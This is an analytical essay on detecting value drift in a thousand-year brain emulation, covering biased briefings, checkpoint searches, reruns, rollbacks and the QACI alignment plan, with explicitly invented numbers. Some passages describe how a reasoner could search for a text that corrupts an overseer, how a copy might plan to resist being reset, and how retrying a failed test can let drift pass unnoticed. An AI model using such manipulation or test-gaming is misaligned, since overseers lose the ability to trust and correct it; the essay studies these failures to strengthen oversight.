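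In the early rise, facts and arguments account for nearly all the agreement, and the last 11 months add only one answer, so more of the same material would probably not help. The other 22 changes may be drift, or they may depend on something that a year of reading and practice can't convey. In the steady rise, the copies were still coming to agree with the emulation when the briefings stopped. A second year might well change several more answers, so the copies' remaining disagreements are weaker evidence of drift than those in the early rise.

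If a copy changes its view late in the briefing, the operator should give other copies the same accounts of the veteran's experiences in a different order. If those copies read the accounts that preceded the change in their first week and switch at once, those accounts are responsible. If they switch only after a full year, whatever the order, they may have needed all the accounts, or the long exposure may have worn them down.

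When the pattern is almost flat, it helps to look at the reasons the veteran gave. If she said that 30 of her answers changed because of facts, but the copies who learned those facts didn't change theirs, she is probably wrong about her own reasons or hiding them. If she said that all 50 changes came from lived experience, the flat result is much less suspicious, because a briefing is bad at passing on lived experience.

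The most worrying pattern is a rise and fall in agreement, where copies given short briefings agree with the veteran but copies given longer ones go back to Ana's old answers. Perhaps the longer briefings contain an objection that the shorter ones left out. The veteran knows the objection too, so the operator should ask her why it didn't change her mind.

The operator should also track each question separately, since the answer about the waste might change in the first week and the answer about promises might never change. If most copies with a one-year briefing depart from the shared answer on 20 of the 150 unchanged questions, while the comparison copies do so on only 2, the briefing has probably changed something besides the briefed copies' knowledge of the disputed questions.

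However, a rising curve doesn't prove that the veteran's reasons are good, because a longer briefing also gives a skilled arguer more time to persuade.

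## Keeping the briefing from persuading the fresh copy

If a briefing biases a fresh copy, she may adopt the veteran's answer without a good reason, and the operator will then mistake the veteran's drift for learning.

### What a persuasive briefing costs

In the earlier example, a briefed fresh copy moved to the veteran's answer in 70% of learning cases and 20% of drift cases, so a move lowered the probability of drift from 30% to 11%. Those rates, like the ones below, are invented.

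A more persuasive briefing might raise the 20% to 60%. The ratio then falls to about 1.2, and a move leaves the probability of drift at 27%, close to where it started. Persuasion would probably also win over some copies who had wrongly resisted good reasons, but the third row of the table shows that this doesn't help much.

| Briefing | Moves if learning | Moves if drift | Ratio | Probability of drift if she moves | Drift cases she accepts, out of 15 |
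|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 11% | 3 |
| Persuasive in drift cases | 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 27% | 9 |
| Persuasive in both | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 22% | 9 |

In the second row, the fresh copy accepts 33 or 34 of the 50 changed answers instead of 27 or 28. The operator could easily mistake this for good news, because the veteran seems to have explained herself better.

The operator also cannot make up for a persuasive briefing by giving it to more copies. At a ratio of 1.2, about eight independent copies would have to change their views to provide as much evidence as one copy does after a neutral briefing. Copies who read the same text are far from independent, because they all share Ana's weaknesses.

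### How a briefing can mislead

A briefing can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, if the veteran has read 40 studies of whether hunger harms later generations, and 12 found lasting harm while 28 found none, a briefing that accurately describes only the 12 could mislead the fresh copy.

The order of the material matters too. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, note that people can reach different decisions from the same information when its order changes. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, gives the example of an ambiguous symbol between the letter A and the number 14. People who start from the A read the symbol as a B, while those who start from the 14 often read it as a 13. Similarly, a fresh copy who first reads about starving children may see the irreplaceable resource as a means of rescue, while one who first reads about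 its importance to later generations may see it as those generations' property.

Wording can have the same effect. The experiments on philosophers showed that even experts answer differently when a case mentions deaths instead of lives saved. Loaded terms are harder to spot than that kind of change. Calling the resource an "inheritance" in the briefing implies that later generations have a claim to it, which is part of what the fresh copy has to decide.

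The fresh copy may also feel that an older self who shares her character and has thought for 1,000 years must know better. People give weight to much less impressive sources. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a culprit's face with possible matches. They judged a face more similar if the researchers told them that facial recognition software had found it more similar, although the researchers had assigned this information at random. In the part of the study that tested the software's influence, 74% of participants picked one of the faces as the culprit's, but none of the faces belonged to the culprit.

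An authority's opinion sometimes makes people hesitate rather than agree. In a 2009 experiment, some fingerprint specialists received conclusions supposedly reached by an internationally recognised expert. They gave fewer definite answers than specialists who received no such information, and made fewer errors. A fresh copy who is in awe of the veteran might likewise hesitate to commit herself, which would make her a worse baseline even if she never adopted the veteran's view.

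The veteran can also exploit Ana's particular weaknesses. She remembers some of the arguments that won her over soon after the scan, and which of them she later regretted accepting. If Ana at 40 hated to seem callous, the veteran could make every objection to the veteran's view sound callous. She might do this without meaning to deceive, because those were the arguments that convinced her.

Warning the fresh copy is unlikely to be enough. *Bias is persistent* cites a meta-analysis covering 8,474 people, in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts despite instructions to ignore it. Dror calls the belief that willpower can remove bias an "illusion of control", and adds that trying to resist a bias can strengthen it.

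### Whether one page could corrupt someone

Participants in an online discussion of AI safety disagreed about how little text it would take to change a person's values. They were considering a system that would run a hypothetical person, Som, for short periods. One participant wanted to show that one could argue such a system was safe. He or she started by assuming that almost no single page of text "naturally occurring" in the world would corrupt Som's values within an hour. One might then show step by step that larger combinations of Soms were also safe.

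Another participant asked what "naturally occurring" could mean. The first answered that it covered anything the system might receive from the rest of the world. Corrupting pages were probably rare unless the world contained other very powerful reasoners, who could write them. Even if such pages were rare, the first participant would want a much better answer than "I guess it's fine" before running a real system.

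The second participant replied that a model of Som and a fairly crude search, rather than a powerful reasoner, might be enough to write a corrupting page. Also, Soms who each live for an hour can do long work only by passing information to one another. One of them might have a mistaken philosophical insight that corrupts his values, and pass it on to the rest. If this happened by chance, averaging over many runs with different random numbers might remove the error. Averaging would not help if Som was prone to certain bad arguments, either from the start or from living in such a strange environment.

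The last objection was about using the system more than once. Its first output is not naturally occurring, so later inputs that draw on that output aren't either. Someone could ask a series of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to write a corrupting page. The first participant called all these objections reasonable and thought the last was the most serious for the argument's structure.

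Nobody in the exchange produced a corrupting page, so it doesn't show that one exists for Som, let alone for Ana. But Ana's situation is worse than Som's in the respects they discussed, because the veteran is a powerful reasoner and the operator has the original scan, which is an excellent model of the fresh copy. If each draft of a page had a 1% chance of converting a fresh copy for bad reasons, someone who tried 300 drafts on 300 copies would have a 95% chance of finding one that worked.

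An operator could accidentally end up searching for a persuasive briefing. Suppose the first briefing fails to convince the fresh copy, and the operator assumes it was unclear and asks the veteran to rewrite it. After enough rewrites, some version will probably succeed, and the operator will think the explanation has become clear. The operator should therefore fix the number of drafts in advance and have outsiders judge their clarity. The veteran should not see how fresh copies responded to earlier briefings, or she will learn from each check how to pass the next one.

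### Choosing who writes the briefing

The veteran knows the material best and has the most to gain from a favourable result. If she writes the briefing alone, the operator can't tell what she left out. An outsider would have to read a great deal, and may have loyalties too.

Even a temporary loyalty can affect someone's judgement. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students played expert witnesses and assessed a statement by an alleged victim of abuse. They were more likely to find the statement valid if the prosecution had hired them than if the defence had. The briefing's author may likewise want the thousand-year run to succeed if they work for the operator, or to fail if they come from a rival project.

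A better arrangement separates collecting the facts from arguing about them. The veteran supplies her notes and sources, an assistant who doesn't know her answer to the question extracts the relevant facts, and outsiders then check those facts and look for missing ones. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* observes that the most intuitive protection against biasing information is not to have it. Here, the assistant can't slant the summary towards the veteran's answer without knowing it, though her notes may reveal it.

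The fresh copy doesn't need to know at first which conclusion is the veteran's. She should be able to judge whether an argument is good without knowing who wrote it. Complete anonymity is hard to maintain because she may recognise her own turns of phrase, so someone else should rewrite the text in a plain style.

### Giving both sides an author

The facts alone won't convey the veteran's reasoning, so the briefing also has to include arguments. The operator can appoint one writer to defend the veteran's answer and another to defend Ana's old one, giving both the same word limit and the same fact sheet. Each can object to the other's loaded terms, and if they can't agree on a neutral word, the briefing can give both of their terms.

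If the veteran argues against another fresh copy, the contest may be very uneven, because her side will usually have the better arguer. One remedy is to have the veteran write both cases. The operator can show them to readers who don't know her view and ask which one she believes. If they guess correctly 90% of the time, she has probably put more effort or skill into one side. If they do no better than chance, the cases may be fairly balanced, although she could still have withheld the best objection.

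Equal space can also mislead. If 39 of 40 studies found harm and one did not, a briefing that gives each side a page makes the one study look like half of the evidence. The common sheet of facts should state how much evidence supports each side, even if the two authors get equal space for their arguments.

Deliberative polls give some idea of how a balanced briefing affects ordinary people. The organisers survey a representative sample, send participants briefing materials reviewed by people with opposing views, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey. In a 2019 poll called America in One Room, more than 500 registered American voters discussed five issues over a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from nearly 80% to about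 40%. In a series of polls for Texas electricity companies in the 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

So a fresh copy who changes many answers after a balanced briefing has not necessarily been tricked. But these figures don't show whether the participants changed their minds for good reasons, or how much the written briefing contributed. They had also spent days with strangers and experts, and some may have been swayed by the people around them. Ana's operator can separate these influences by giving some copies only the reading and letting others discuss it as well.

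### Many copies with different briefings

*AGI and Lock-in* describes giving many copies different summaries in different orders, which can reveal whether the presentation affected their answers. Five documents can be arranged in 120 orders, too many for an operator with 20 fresh copies to try, but the operator can put each document first for four copies and last for four others. If nearly all the copies who began with the veteran's diary accept her answer and the others don't, the operator should examine the diary more closely.

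The summaries should also have different authors. Twenty rearrangements of one slanted summary would all have the same slant, so comparing the copies would not reveal it.

When the copies compare notes, they may notice omissions that none could have found alone. One might mention an objection that the others never read, and the others can then ask for it and reconsider. But a mistaken idea can spread in the same conversation, as the second participant in the discussion of Som feared.

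Dror distinguishes two ways bias spreads among people who are supposed to check one another. In a "bias cascade", the same misleading information reaches one person after another. In a "bias snowball", each person it influences also becomes a source of bias for the next. For example, a DNA examiner who knows that a witness identified the suspect may lean towards a match. A fingerprint examiner may then hear about both the witness and the DNA result. A court that receives all three conclusions will count the witness's statement more than once.

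In April 2024, according to Dror, a circuit court in Oregon refused to admit testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions, because the second had known those conclusions before starting work. Similarly, if one of Ana's fresh copies says she has accepted the veteran's answer and four others then accept it too, the operator may have only one independent judgement.

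Each copy should therefore record her answer and reasons before talking to any other. The operator should keep both the independent answers and those given after discussion. If 12 of 20 copies accept the veteran's answer independently and 19 accept it after talking, the operator has to find out why seven changed their minds. Learning a fact that most of them had missed would be a better reason than hearing a speech by one eloquent copy.

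*AGI and Lock-in* recognises that the testers may also drift when they see the information that affected the mind under test. It suggests that if even a few testers suspect this has happened, they could raise the alarm and have everyone involved reset to an earlier state. If 17 of Ana's copies accept an argument and three say that the others have stopped sounding like themselves, the operator should not settle the matter by a vote. The three could be wrong, so a new group of copies that took no part in the discussion can read the reasons both sides recorded.

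Finnveden and colleagues also propose dividing the work so that many testers each examine a small part of a mind, in case the whole would corrupt anyone who studied it. The operator could divide a long argument the same way, with ten copies each checking one step without learning where the argument leads. This guards against a copy accepting a weak step because she likes the conclusion, but all ten might miss a word whose meaning changes between the second step and the ninth.

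### Letting the fresh copy ask questions

A written briefing can't anticipate everything the fresh copy will want to know. If she can question the veteran, the veteran has to answer questions that the fresh copy chose. She can ask for the missing 28 studies, ask what the veteran means by "person", or ask why an objection that seems decisive to her carries so little weight with the veteran.

The conversation also lets the veteran see which replies work and try another approach when one fails, much like someone testing drafts on a series of copies. She knows how Ana sounds when close to giving in.

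The operator can make the briefing less persuasive by keeping the exchange slow and in writing. The fresh copy sends a list of questions, and the veteran must answer each within a fixed length. An editor removes flattery, appeals to their shared past and statements that nobody can check. The editor will sometimes remove something important, so the operator should keep the full text for later reviewers.

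It also helps to have one copy question the veteran and another make the decision. Dror recommends a similar division for judges. A judge who rules evidence inadmissible has already seen it and may still be influenced by it, so a different judge should preside. Ana's operator could let one fresh copy question the veteran for a month and report the facts and arguments that emerged. A second copy, who never dealt with the veteran, would then answer the test question. If only the first copy is convinced, she was persuaded by something the report didn't convey. That may have been the veteran's charm, or an understanding that takes a month to acquire.

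### Recording an answer before each disclosure

Forensic scientists face a similar problem, because what they know about a case can change what they see in the evidence. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. Each expert examined a pair of prints they had judged a clear match in a real investigation about five years earlier. A colleague falsely told them that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case, then asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints.

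Only one expert again called the prints a match. Three now said they definitely did not match, and the fifth said there was too little information to decide. Two other experienced examiners, who did not know about the experiment, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

The study tested only five people, and nobody re-examined the same prints without the misleading story, so ordinary inconsistency may explain part of the result. In another experiment from 2006, six experts re-examined prints in 48 trials and reversed their earlier decisions in six, mostly when the prints were difficult or they had received extra information about the case. Four changes out of five is a high rate by comparison. Dror and colleagues acknowledge that their misleading story was also unusually strong.

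Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure for reducing such effects. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. Otherwise the examiner may find features in a blurred mark because the suspect's print has them. Dror and Kukucka's expanded version applies the idea to other kinds of expert decision. Experts start with the actual evidence, then receive other relevant information, starting with what is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them.

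Ana's operator could reveal a briefing in the same way and have each fresh copy record her answer before each new disclosure. The table shows invented results for 20 copies answering the question about the irreplaceable resource.

| What the copies have received so far | Copies who give the veteran's answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 1 |
| Facts that outsiders have checked | 9 |
| Unsigned arguments on both sides | 12 |
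| The veteran's own reasons, unsigned | 13 |
| The news that those reasons are the veteran's | 19 |

Six copies changed their answers at the last stage, which added no fact or argument about the resource. They were probably deferring to the veteran. An operator who gave the copies all the material at once would have seen only the final count of 19.

The copies should also record how confident they are. *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), an early proposal for the procedure, treats it as reasonable for examiners to revise a judgement they had marked as tentative. If they had been very confident, another examiner should review the case without knowing the result, or the rules could forbid the change. For Ana, a review makes more sense than a ban, because a copy who was 95% sure of her old answer may be right to abandon it after learning a decisive fact, and the briefing is meant to give her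 that chance.

Recording answers can affect the result. Otgaar and colleagues describe a study in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one. Those who had first said "innocent" tended to acquit, and those who had first said "guilty" were more likely to convict. A fresh copy might similarly stick to her first answer because she has written it down. To measure this, the operator can have half of the copies answer at every stage and the other half only at the end. If 12 of 20 in the first group finally accept the veteran's answer, compared with 17 of 20 in the second, writing down earlier answers may have made some copies less willing to change them.

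It is also hard to say which material is least biasing. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's allegation of abuse, given a video of the interview, a transcript and the suspect's statement. About 37% would have read the transcript, then watched the video and ended with the suspect's statement, while 31% would have started with the video and then read the transcript. Some considered the video the most accurate record, and others worried that the child's emotions would influence them. Ana's operator would have the same difficulty with the veteran's diary, which is the most direct record of her experience and probably the most moving.

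Experimental support for sequencing is mixed. *Bias is persistent* tested it with 308 lay people who assessed an offender's risk of reoffending, and found that putting the most relevant information first did not protect them from irrelevant details. So revealing the briefing in stages may not stop it from persuading the fresh copy, but it does leave a record of when she changed her mind, and the operator can then examine what she had just been told.

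The fingerprint analogy also has a limit. An examiner doesn't need a suspect's confession, because it has no bearing on whether two prints match. But in a moral question, a vivid account of hunger might bias the fresh copy or be exactly what it needs to understand, and people may disagree about which.

### Briefing a copy for the other side

The operator can test how persuasive the briefing is by giving another fresh copy an equally good briefing for the conclusion the veteran rejects. If each copy shifts toward whichever conclusion its briefing supports, the shifts are evidence that the briefings are persuasive, but only weak evidence of which conclusion is right.

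On the 50 changed questions, however, the answer the veteran rejects is the one the fresh copy already gives. A copy who receives a briefing for it has no other answer to move to. The operator can instead use questions on which the veteran and the fresh copy agree, and brief some copies for the answer that both reject. Suppose 50 of these questions are about as hard for Ana as the changed ones, and the authors have the same skill and the same amount of space. Three invented results might look like this:

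| Moves to the veteran's answer, on 50 changed questions | Moves to the rejected answer, on 50 unchanged questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 3 | A skilful briefing alone seldom moves Ana |
| 28 | 26 | Ana moves to whichever side the briefing supports |
| 8 | 7 | Neither kind of briefing has much effect |

The first result is the most encouraging for the veteran, but it isn't proof. The unchanged answers survived 1,000 years of thought, perhaps because the arguments against them are weak. Even an author who tries hard may be unable to argue against them as well as the veteran can argue for her new answers.

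A second version of the control uses the changed questions and asks the copies how confident they are, instead of asking for a yes or no. Suppose fresh copies begin 60% confident that it is wrong to use up the resource. The veteran's briefing lowers this to 25% in one group, and a briefing for the old answer raises it to 90% in another. The operator can then give each group the other briefing. If both groups end near 30%, the veteran's case seems stronger in either order. If each group ends up agreeing with the briefing it read last, the copies' answers provide very little evidence about the change.

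The control is morally troubling. To make a weak case as convincing as a strong one, an author may have to leave out important facts or create a false impression, and the fresh copy may come to believe something the operator knows is wrong. Dror and colleagues handled a milder version of this problem by asking for consent in advance. Months before the test, their fingerprint experts had signed a form agreeing to be tested at some point in the following year, without knowing when.

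Ana could have given similar permission before her scan. The operator could also tell every copy that some briefings are one-sided, without saying which, and give each copy the full facts as soon as she has answered. The warning would make the copies more suspicious of honest briefings too. The operator can still compare the two groups because both receive it, but the briefings will probably sway the copies less often, so the operator may need more copies to detect a difference.

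## What checkpoints and rollback add

A fresh copy can show that one of Ana's answers has changed since the scan, but not when it changed or what was happening to her at the time. The operator can investigate both by starting copies from the 100 checkpoints and questioning them, which leaves the veteran unchanged. Rolling the veteran back to a checkpoint is a repair, but it discards everything she has experienced since that checkpoint. If the operator hasn't diagnosed the problem first, it may come back.

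### Finding the decade in which an answer changed

When she was scanned, Ana thought it was wrong to use up an irreplaceable resource to end hunger, but the veteran thinks it isn't. To find out when she changed her mind, the operator starts a copy from the year-500 checkpoint and asks it the same question. If the copy gives the old answer, the change came later, so the operator next tries the year-750 checkpoint. Each check roughly halves the period in which the change could have happened.

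| Check | Checkpoint | Answer | The change came between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 500 | Old | 500 and 1,000 |
| 2 | Year 750 | New | 500 and 750 |
| 3 | Year 620 | New | 500 and 620 |
| 4 | Year 560 | Old | 560 and 620 |
| 5 | Year 590 | Old | 590 and 620 |
| 6 | Year 600 | Old | 600 and 620 |
| 7 | Year 610 | Old | 610 and 620 |

Seven checks are always enough, because seven yes-or-no results can distinguish 128 intervals and the run has only 100. But one wrong result sends every later check to the wrong part of the run. If each copy gives a wrong result 5.3% of the time, as in the earlier estimate, a search that uses one copy per check has a 32% chance of at least one wrong result. Taking the majority answer of five copies at each checkpoint reduces that to about 1%, but requires starting 35 copies.

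The method also assumes that the answer changed once and stayed changed. If Ana adopted the new answer in year 200, gave it up in year 400 and returned to it in year 615, the search above would find only the last change. Questioning every tenth checkpoint first would reveal most such reversals. If Ana instead wavered for 300 years, the search will still pick out a single decade, although nothing special happened in it. Disagreement among copies from the surrounding checkpoints is a sign of such a gradual change.

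Halving saves a lot of work on one question but not much on 50. If the 50 changes are scattered at random, the searches will together use about 80 of the 99 checkpoints from year 10 to year 990. The operator might as well question all 99, which also shows whether the changes cluster. A dozen answers that changed in the same decade probably have a common cause.

Once the operator knows the decade, the next step is to look up what Ana read, whom she met and what she wrote in those years. If the operator recorded everything that reached her and any random numbers the software used, they can replay the ten years exactly, save her state every day, and then narrow the decade to a single day with twelve more halvings.

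### Rerunning the decade

The operator can know when Ana's answer changed without knowing why. Suppose in year 614 she read an essay about scarcity, quarrelled with a friend and began a new calculation. The operator can start several copies from the year-610 checkpoint, let each live through the decade again with different random numbers, and count how many change their answer.

Biologists have done this with bacteria. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) discusses an experiment that Lenski began in February 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* in identical surroundings. Every 75 days, or 500 generations, the laboratory freezes what is left of each population after moving some cells to fresh food. Researchers can revive these samples and let them evolve again.

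In one population, some of the bacteria evolved to feed on citrate after more than 30,000 generations. Bacteria that couldn't do this lived alongside them for another 10,000 generations, then vanished between the samples from generations 43,500 and 44,000. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, suspected that the citrate eaters had evolved into stronger competitors. Because a helpful mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread, any such mutation should already have been present in the last sample before the extinction. The researchers started 20 populations from that sample, ran each for 500 generations and expected the extinction to recur in most or all of them.

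The extinction did not recur in any of these populations, or in 20 others from generation 40,000. When the researchers returned the extinct type to later populations, it re-established itself, even in populations from 6,000 generations after it had died out. They concluded that a rare accident, such as soap residue in a flask, had killed it.

Twenty reruns can easily distinguish a rare accident from a nearly certain outcome, which is often all the operator needs to know. They can't show that something never happens, because an event with a 14% chance in each rerun would still be absent from all 20 about one time in 20.

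If 19 of 20 copies of Ana come to the new answer, it is a consistent response to what happens in that decade. That response could be learning, as when nearly everyone who works through a proof accepts it, or it could be a consistent error. Ana's weakness for elegant theories would affect all 20 copies, and so would a fault in the software's rules for learning. If only one copy changes her answer, the original change depended on luck, but she may have been lucky enough to find a sound argument that the other 19 missed.

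The operator can learn more by changing one thing at a time. As an invented example, suppose 40 copies live through the decade and all read the same essay. Of the 20 that live through it unchanged, 18 change their answer, but only 3 of the 20 without a certain companion do. The companion then matters much more than the essay. He may have explained it well or made disagreement unpleasant, and the operator can read the conversations to find out which. If he is also an emulation, the operator has to restart him from the same date as the copies, or he will remember how the argument ended.

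The cause may also come before the decade in which the answer changed. Turner and colleagues had to allow for the time a mutation takes to spread, and an idea may also take decades to affect an answer. If Ana formed the idea in year 540, nearly every rerun from year 610 will repeat the change, and nothing that happened between 610 and 620 will explain it. The operator then has to rerun from earlier checkpoints to year 620. If 18 of 20 copies from year 560 change their answer but only 4 of 20 from year 530 do, the important event probably happened between those two dates.

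These reruns take a lot of computing. Rerunning one decade 20 times adds up to 200 subjective years, a fifth of the veteran's whole run. If the 50 changes fell in 40 different decades, rerunning each decade 20 times would take 8,000 subjective years. An operator would probably rerun only the decades in which many answers changed, or in which the changes with the most serious consequences occurred.

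### Using a checkpoint as an interpreter

A copy from year 610 can help with a problem that briefings could not fully solve. She knows nearly everything the veteran knew when the veteran changed her mind, so she can follow the veteran's reasons without a year of preparation. But she still holds the old answer and has no new conclusion to defend. The operator can ask her to judge whether the reasons are good and to explain them to a fresh copy.

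*AGI and Lock-in* also applies its idea of supervision by less-informed versions to research. Copies who spend much less time on a topic would have to approve every new insight or design.

However, the year-610 copy may herself have drifted over those 610 years. She may already use "person" in the veteran's sense without noticing that the fresh copy doesn't. And if 19 of 20 reruns from her checkpoint reach the new answer, she is probably already close to accepting it, so her approval adds little evidence.

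Several interpreters are better than one. Suppose copies from years 400 and 610 find the veteran's explanation convincing, while copies from year 200 and fresh copies don't understand it. Ana probably acquired the missing understanding between years 200 and 400, so the operator can search that period for material to add to the briefing. If the year-200 copies understand the explanation but reject it, a longer briefing is less likely to help.

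### Slow drift between checkpoints

Checking each checkpoint only against the one before it would be convenient, because two copies of Ana ten years apart have almost everything in common and need little briefing. If every checkpoint passed, the operator might conclude that no drift had occurred during the run.

That conclusion would be wrong if the change were slow. Suppose 0.25% of Ana's settled answers change in each ten-year interval, which is half a question out of 200. By the earlier formula, the expected share of disagreements between neighbouring checkpoints is:

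*D* = 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.0025 = 0.102

That comes to 20.4 disagreements out of 200, compared with 20 from ordinary inconsistency alone. Chance often moves such a count up or down by 4, so nobody would notice the extra 0.4. But after 100 intervals, a quarter of the answers will have changed, assuming none changes twice.

| Years between the two copies | Settled answers changed | Expected disagreements out of 200 |
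|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 20.4 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 24 |
| 250 | 6.25% | 30 |
| 500 | 12.5% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 60 |

A longer test would be impractical because the operator would need about 180,000 questions to distinguish 10.2% from 10% with reasonable confidence. Questioning many copies from each checkpoint would reduce the noise, but even an accurate count would show only about one changed answer every 20 years, and few operators would stop a project over that.

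The operator should compare every checkpoint with both the original scan and the neighbouring checkpoints. Comparing neighbours is the easiest way to trace a sudden change, but a slow change becomes visible only between copies separated by a long gap.

This is easy to forget when each approved state becomes the standard for the next. Shulman suggested that when a job outlasts one short-lived copy, its owners could let a copy learn what the job requires, save her new state and make further copies from that. Doing this for one job may do little harm. But if the owners repeat it 100 times and test each saved state only against the one before, the final state can be very different from the person they started with.

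### What a rollback loses

Suppose the operator decides that the change in year 615 was drift and rolls the veteran back to year 610, so she loses 390 years. If her 50 changed answers were spread evenly over the run, about 20 of them changed in those years. On the earlier assumption that 70% of changes are learning, the rollback undoes about 14 changes from learning and 6 from drift. It leaves about 9 changes from drift before year 610. To remove those too, the operator would have to go back almost to the scan.

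After a rollback, the veteran has to live the discarded centuries again. Under the same conditions she will drift, on average, as much as her copies do, so rolling back helps only if those centuries went worse than usual or the operator changes something. If only one in 20 rerun copies repeats the change, rolling back will probably remove it, but if 19 in 20 do, it has about a 5% chance of removing it unless the operator also removes the cause.

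Sometimes the operator can remove the cause without a rollback. If the answer rested on a false statistic, showing the veteran the correct one and asking her to think again may be enough. She keeps her memories of the 390 years, and the operator can check whether the other answers that depended on the statistic change too. This is less promising when the cause was two centuries of ridicule, because by then she may find the view she gave up ridiculous herself.

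The operator will want to save the work from the lost years. At 1,000 words a day, 390 years of notes come to about 142 million words, which the restarted Ana could read in a little over three years. She would understand them far better than a fresh copy would. But if an argument in the notes caused the drift, reading them may lead her through the same change in three years instead of five.

Leaving that argument out may not be enough, because later notes will rely on its conclusion. The safest material is whatever outsiders can check without sharing the veteran's values, such as measurements, proofs and records of forecasts. But this is also the part of her work that depends least on philosophical judgement, so an operator who passed on nothing else would lose much of what the run was for. One compromise is to give the notes to one restarted copy and not to another, let both work for ten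 years, and compare their answers with those of the year-610 checkpoint. If only the copy with the notes has moved back toward the discarded answer, the operator can at least look for the passages that caused it.

### Resetting as a routine

An operator who expects drift could reset the emulation on a schedule, without waiting for a test to fail. Shulman's short-lived workers are an early example. He also imagined resetting teams of inspectors who enforce a treaty between rival countries. Each country could safely let the other's inspectors in, because a reset would erase any secrets they had seen. That erasure would be a serious loss in a project meant to accumulate understanding. *AGI and Lock-in* also says that constantly resetting every system is incompatible with acting competently in the world.

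The virtual library in the hourly reset described earlier is meant to get around this. Each copy of the scientist has only an hour to drift, but the library lasts for a thousand years, or nearly nine million hours. As with Som, one copy can pass a bad argument on to the rest, so the project as a whole can still drift. A copy who dislikes being reset could also leave a plan for preventing it.

QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", extends this idea into a plan for defining an AI system's goal through one person's judgement. Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* describes a person generating a large file of random data on a computer and reading it immediately. If the file looks random, as it will in reality, the person needs to do nothing more. If it contained a message, they would think about it for a while and store an answer. The AI's goal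 depends on what that answer would have been if the file had contained a particular message.

The initial message might ask for an action that would save the world. The person's answer becomes the message in another rerun of the same interval, and the reruns continue until an answer begins with an agreed phrase meaning the person has finished. The rest of that answer is a formula for scoring the AI's possible actions. As in Christiano's scheme, nobody has to run all of this, because the AI can guess how it would turn out. Leake presents the procedure as a way for the user to carry out a long reflection.

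Every rerun starts with the same person at the same moment, so the person never ages past the end of the interval. Only the message differs between reruns. The interval comes before the AI's launch, and the plan doesn't require the AI to write the questions, which is meant to stop it from manipulating the person.

In Leake and Persson's formal version, a new message must be exactly as long as the random file it replaces, with padding if necessary. A one-gigabyte file therefore allows a message of up to a gigabyte, which is roughly 170 million words of plain text, or nearly four years of full-time reading. In a one-day interval, the person could read less than a thousandth of it, so the earlier reruns would have to organise the message well, and the later reruns would have to trust the earlier ones.

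A critic of the plan imagined that somewhere in a chain of millions of reruns, the person would drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and pass nonsense to the next rerun. A defender suggested asking 1,000 slightly different versions of each question and discarding garbled answers, which should deal with such accidents. The defender had no solution for a strange idea spreading through the whole chain, but thought this was unlikely enough that the plan was still promising.

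Routine resets do make such an idea easier to trace. Anything that passes from one rerun to the next is in the message, so an investigator can use binary search to find the stored message where the idea first appears, and then read it. Reading a checkpoint of a brain is much harder. Shulman wanted the inspectors' messages to be public, and short enough that nobody could hide a code in them. Public messages would suit Ana's project too, but short ones would limit how much philosophy she could pass on.

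### Retrying until the test is passed

The operator could test Ana at the end of every ten-year interval instead of resetting her on a schedule. If she fails, the operator would roll her back to the start of the interval and let her repeat it until she passes. Suppose each interval has a 1% chance of sudden drift, and the test detects 80% of drift but gives a false alarm in 10% of the intervals without it. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes they stay the same throughout the run.

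Without any test, the chance of drift somewhere in 100 intervals is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With the test, an interval can pass in two ways. Either drift occurs and the test misses it (0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002), or no drift occurs and no false alarm sounds (0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891). The chance that an interval contains drift, given that it passed, is therefore:

0.002 / (0.002 + 0.891) = 0.22%

Over 100 intervals, the chance that any drift survives is about 20%. The operator should expect about 12 rollbacks along the way, 11 of them false alarms. They would add about 120 subjective years to the run. (They may also suppress legitimate changes or wrong the veteran.)

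| Test | Expected rollbacks | Share that are false alarms | Chance that some drift survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 63% |
| Catches 80%, with 10% false alarms | 12 | 93% | 20% |
| Catches 20%, with 10% false alarms | 11 | 98% | 59% |
| Catches 80%, with 10% false alarms, and must fail her twice | 1.7 | 61% | 31% |

The test that catches only 20% of drift is almost useless, since it only lowers the share of runs in which some drift survives from 63% to 59%. Yet it causes about as many rollbacks as the good test does, so the number of rollbacks is hardly any evidence of how much drift a test catches. An operator who has ordered 11 rollbacks may still feel that the system is working.

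In the last row, the operator repeats a failed test with new questions and rolls Ana back only if she fails again. If the two results are independent, this avoids ten of the 12 rollbacks but raises the chance that drift survives from 20% to 31%. Whether the added risk is acceptable depends on how much one values the ten decades of Ana's work that the retest saves.

Retrying works much less well when drift in a particular interval has a regular cause. Suppose a persuasive companion gives every rerun of one decade a 90% chance of drift. The test still catches 80% of cases, so a rerun passes with undetected drift 18% of the time and without drift 9% of the time. The operator gets a pass after three or four attempts on average, but two-thirds of the copies that pass have drifted. Anyone who saw only the final result would think the problem had been fixed.

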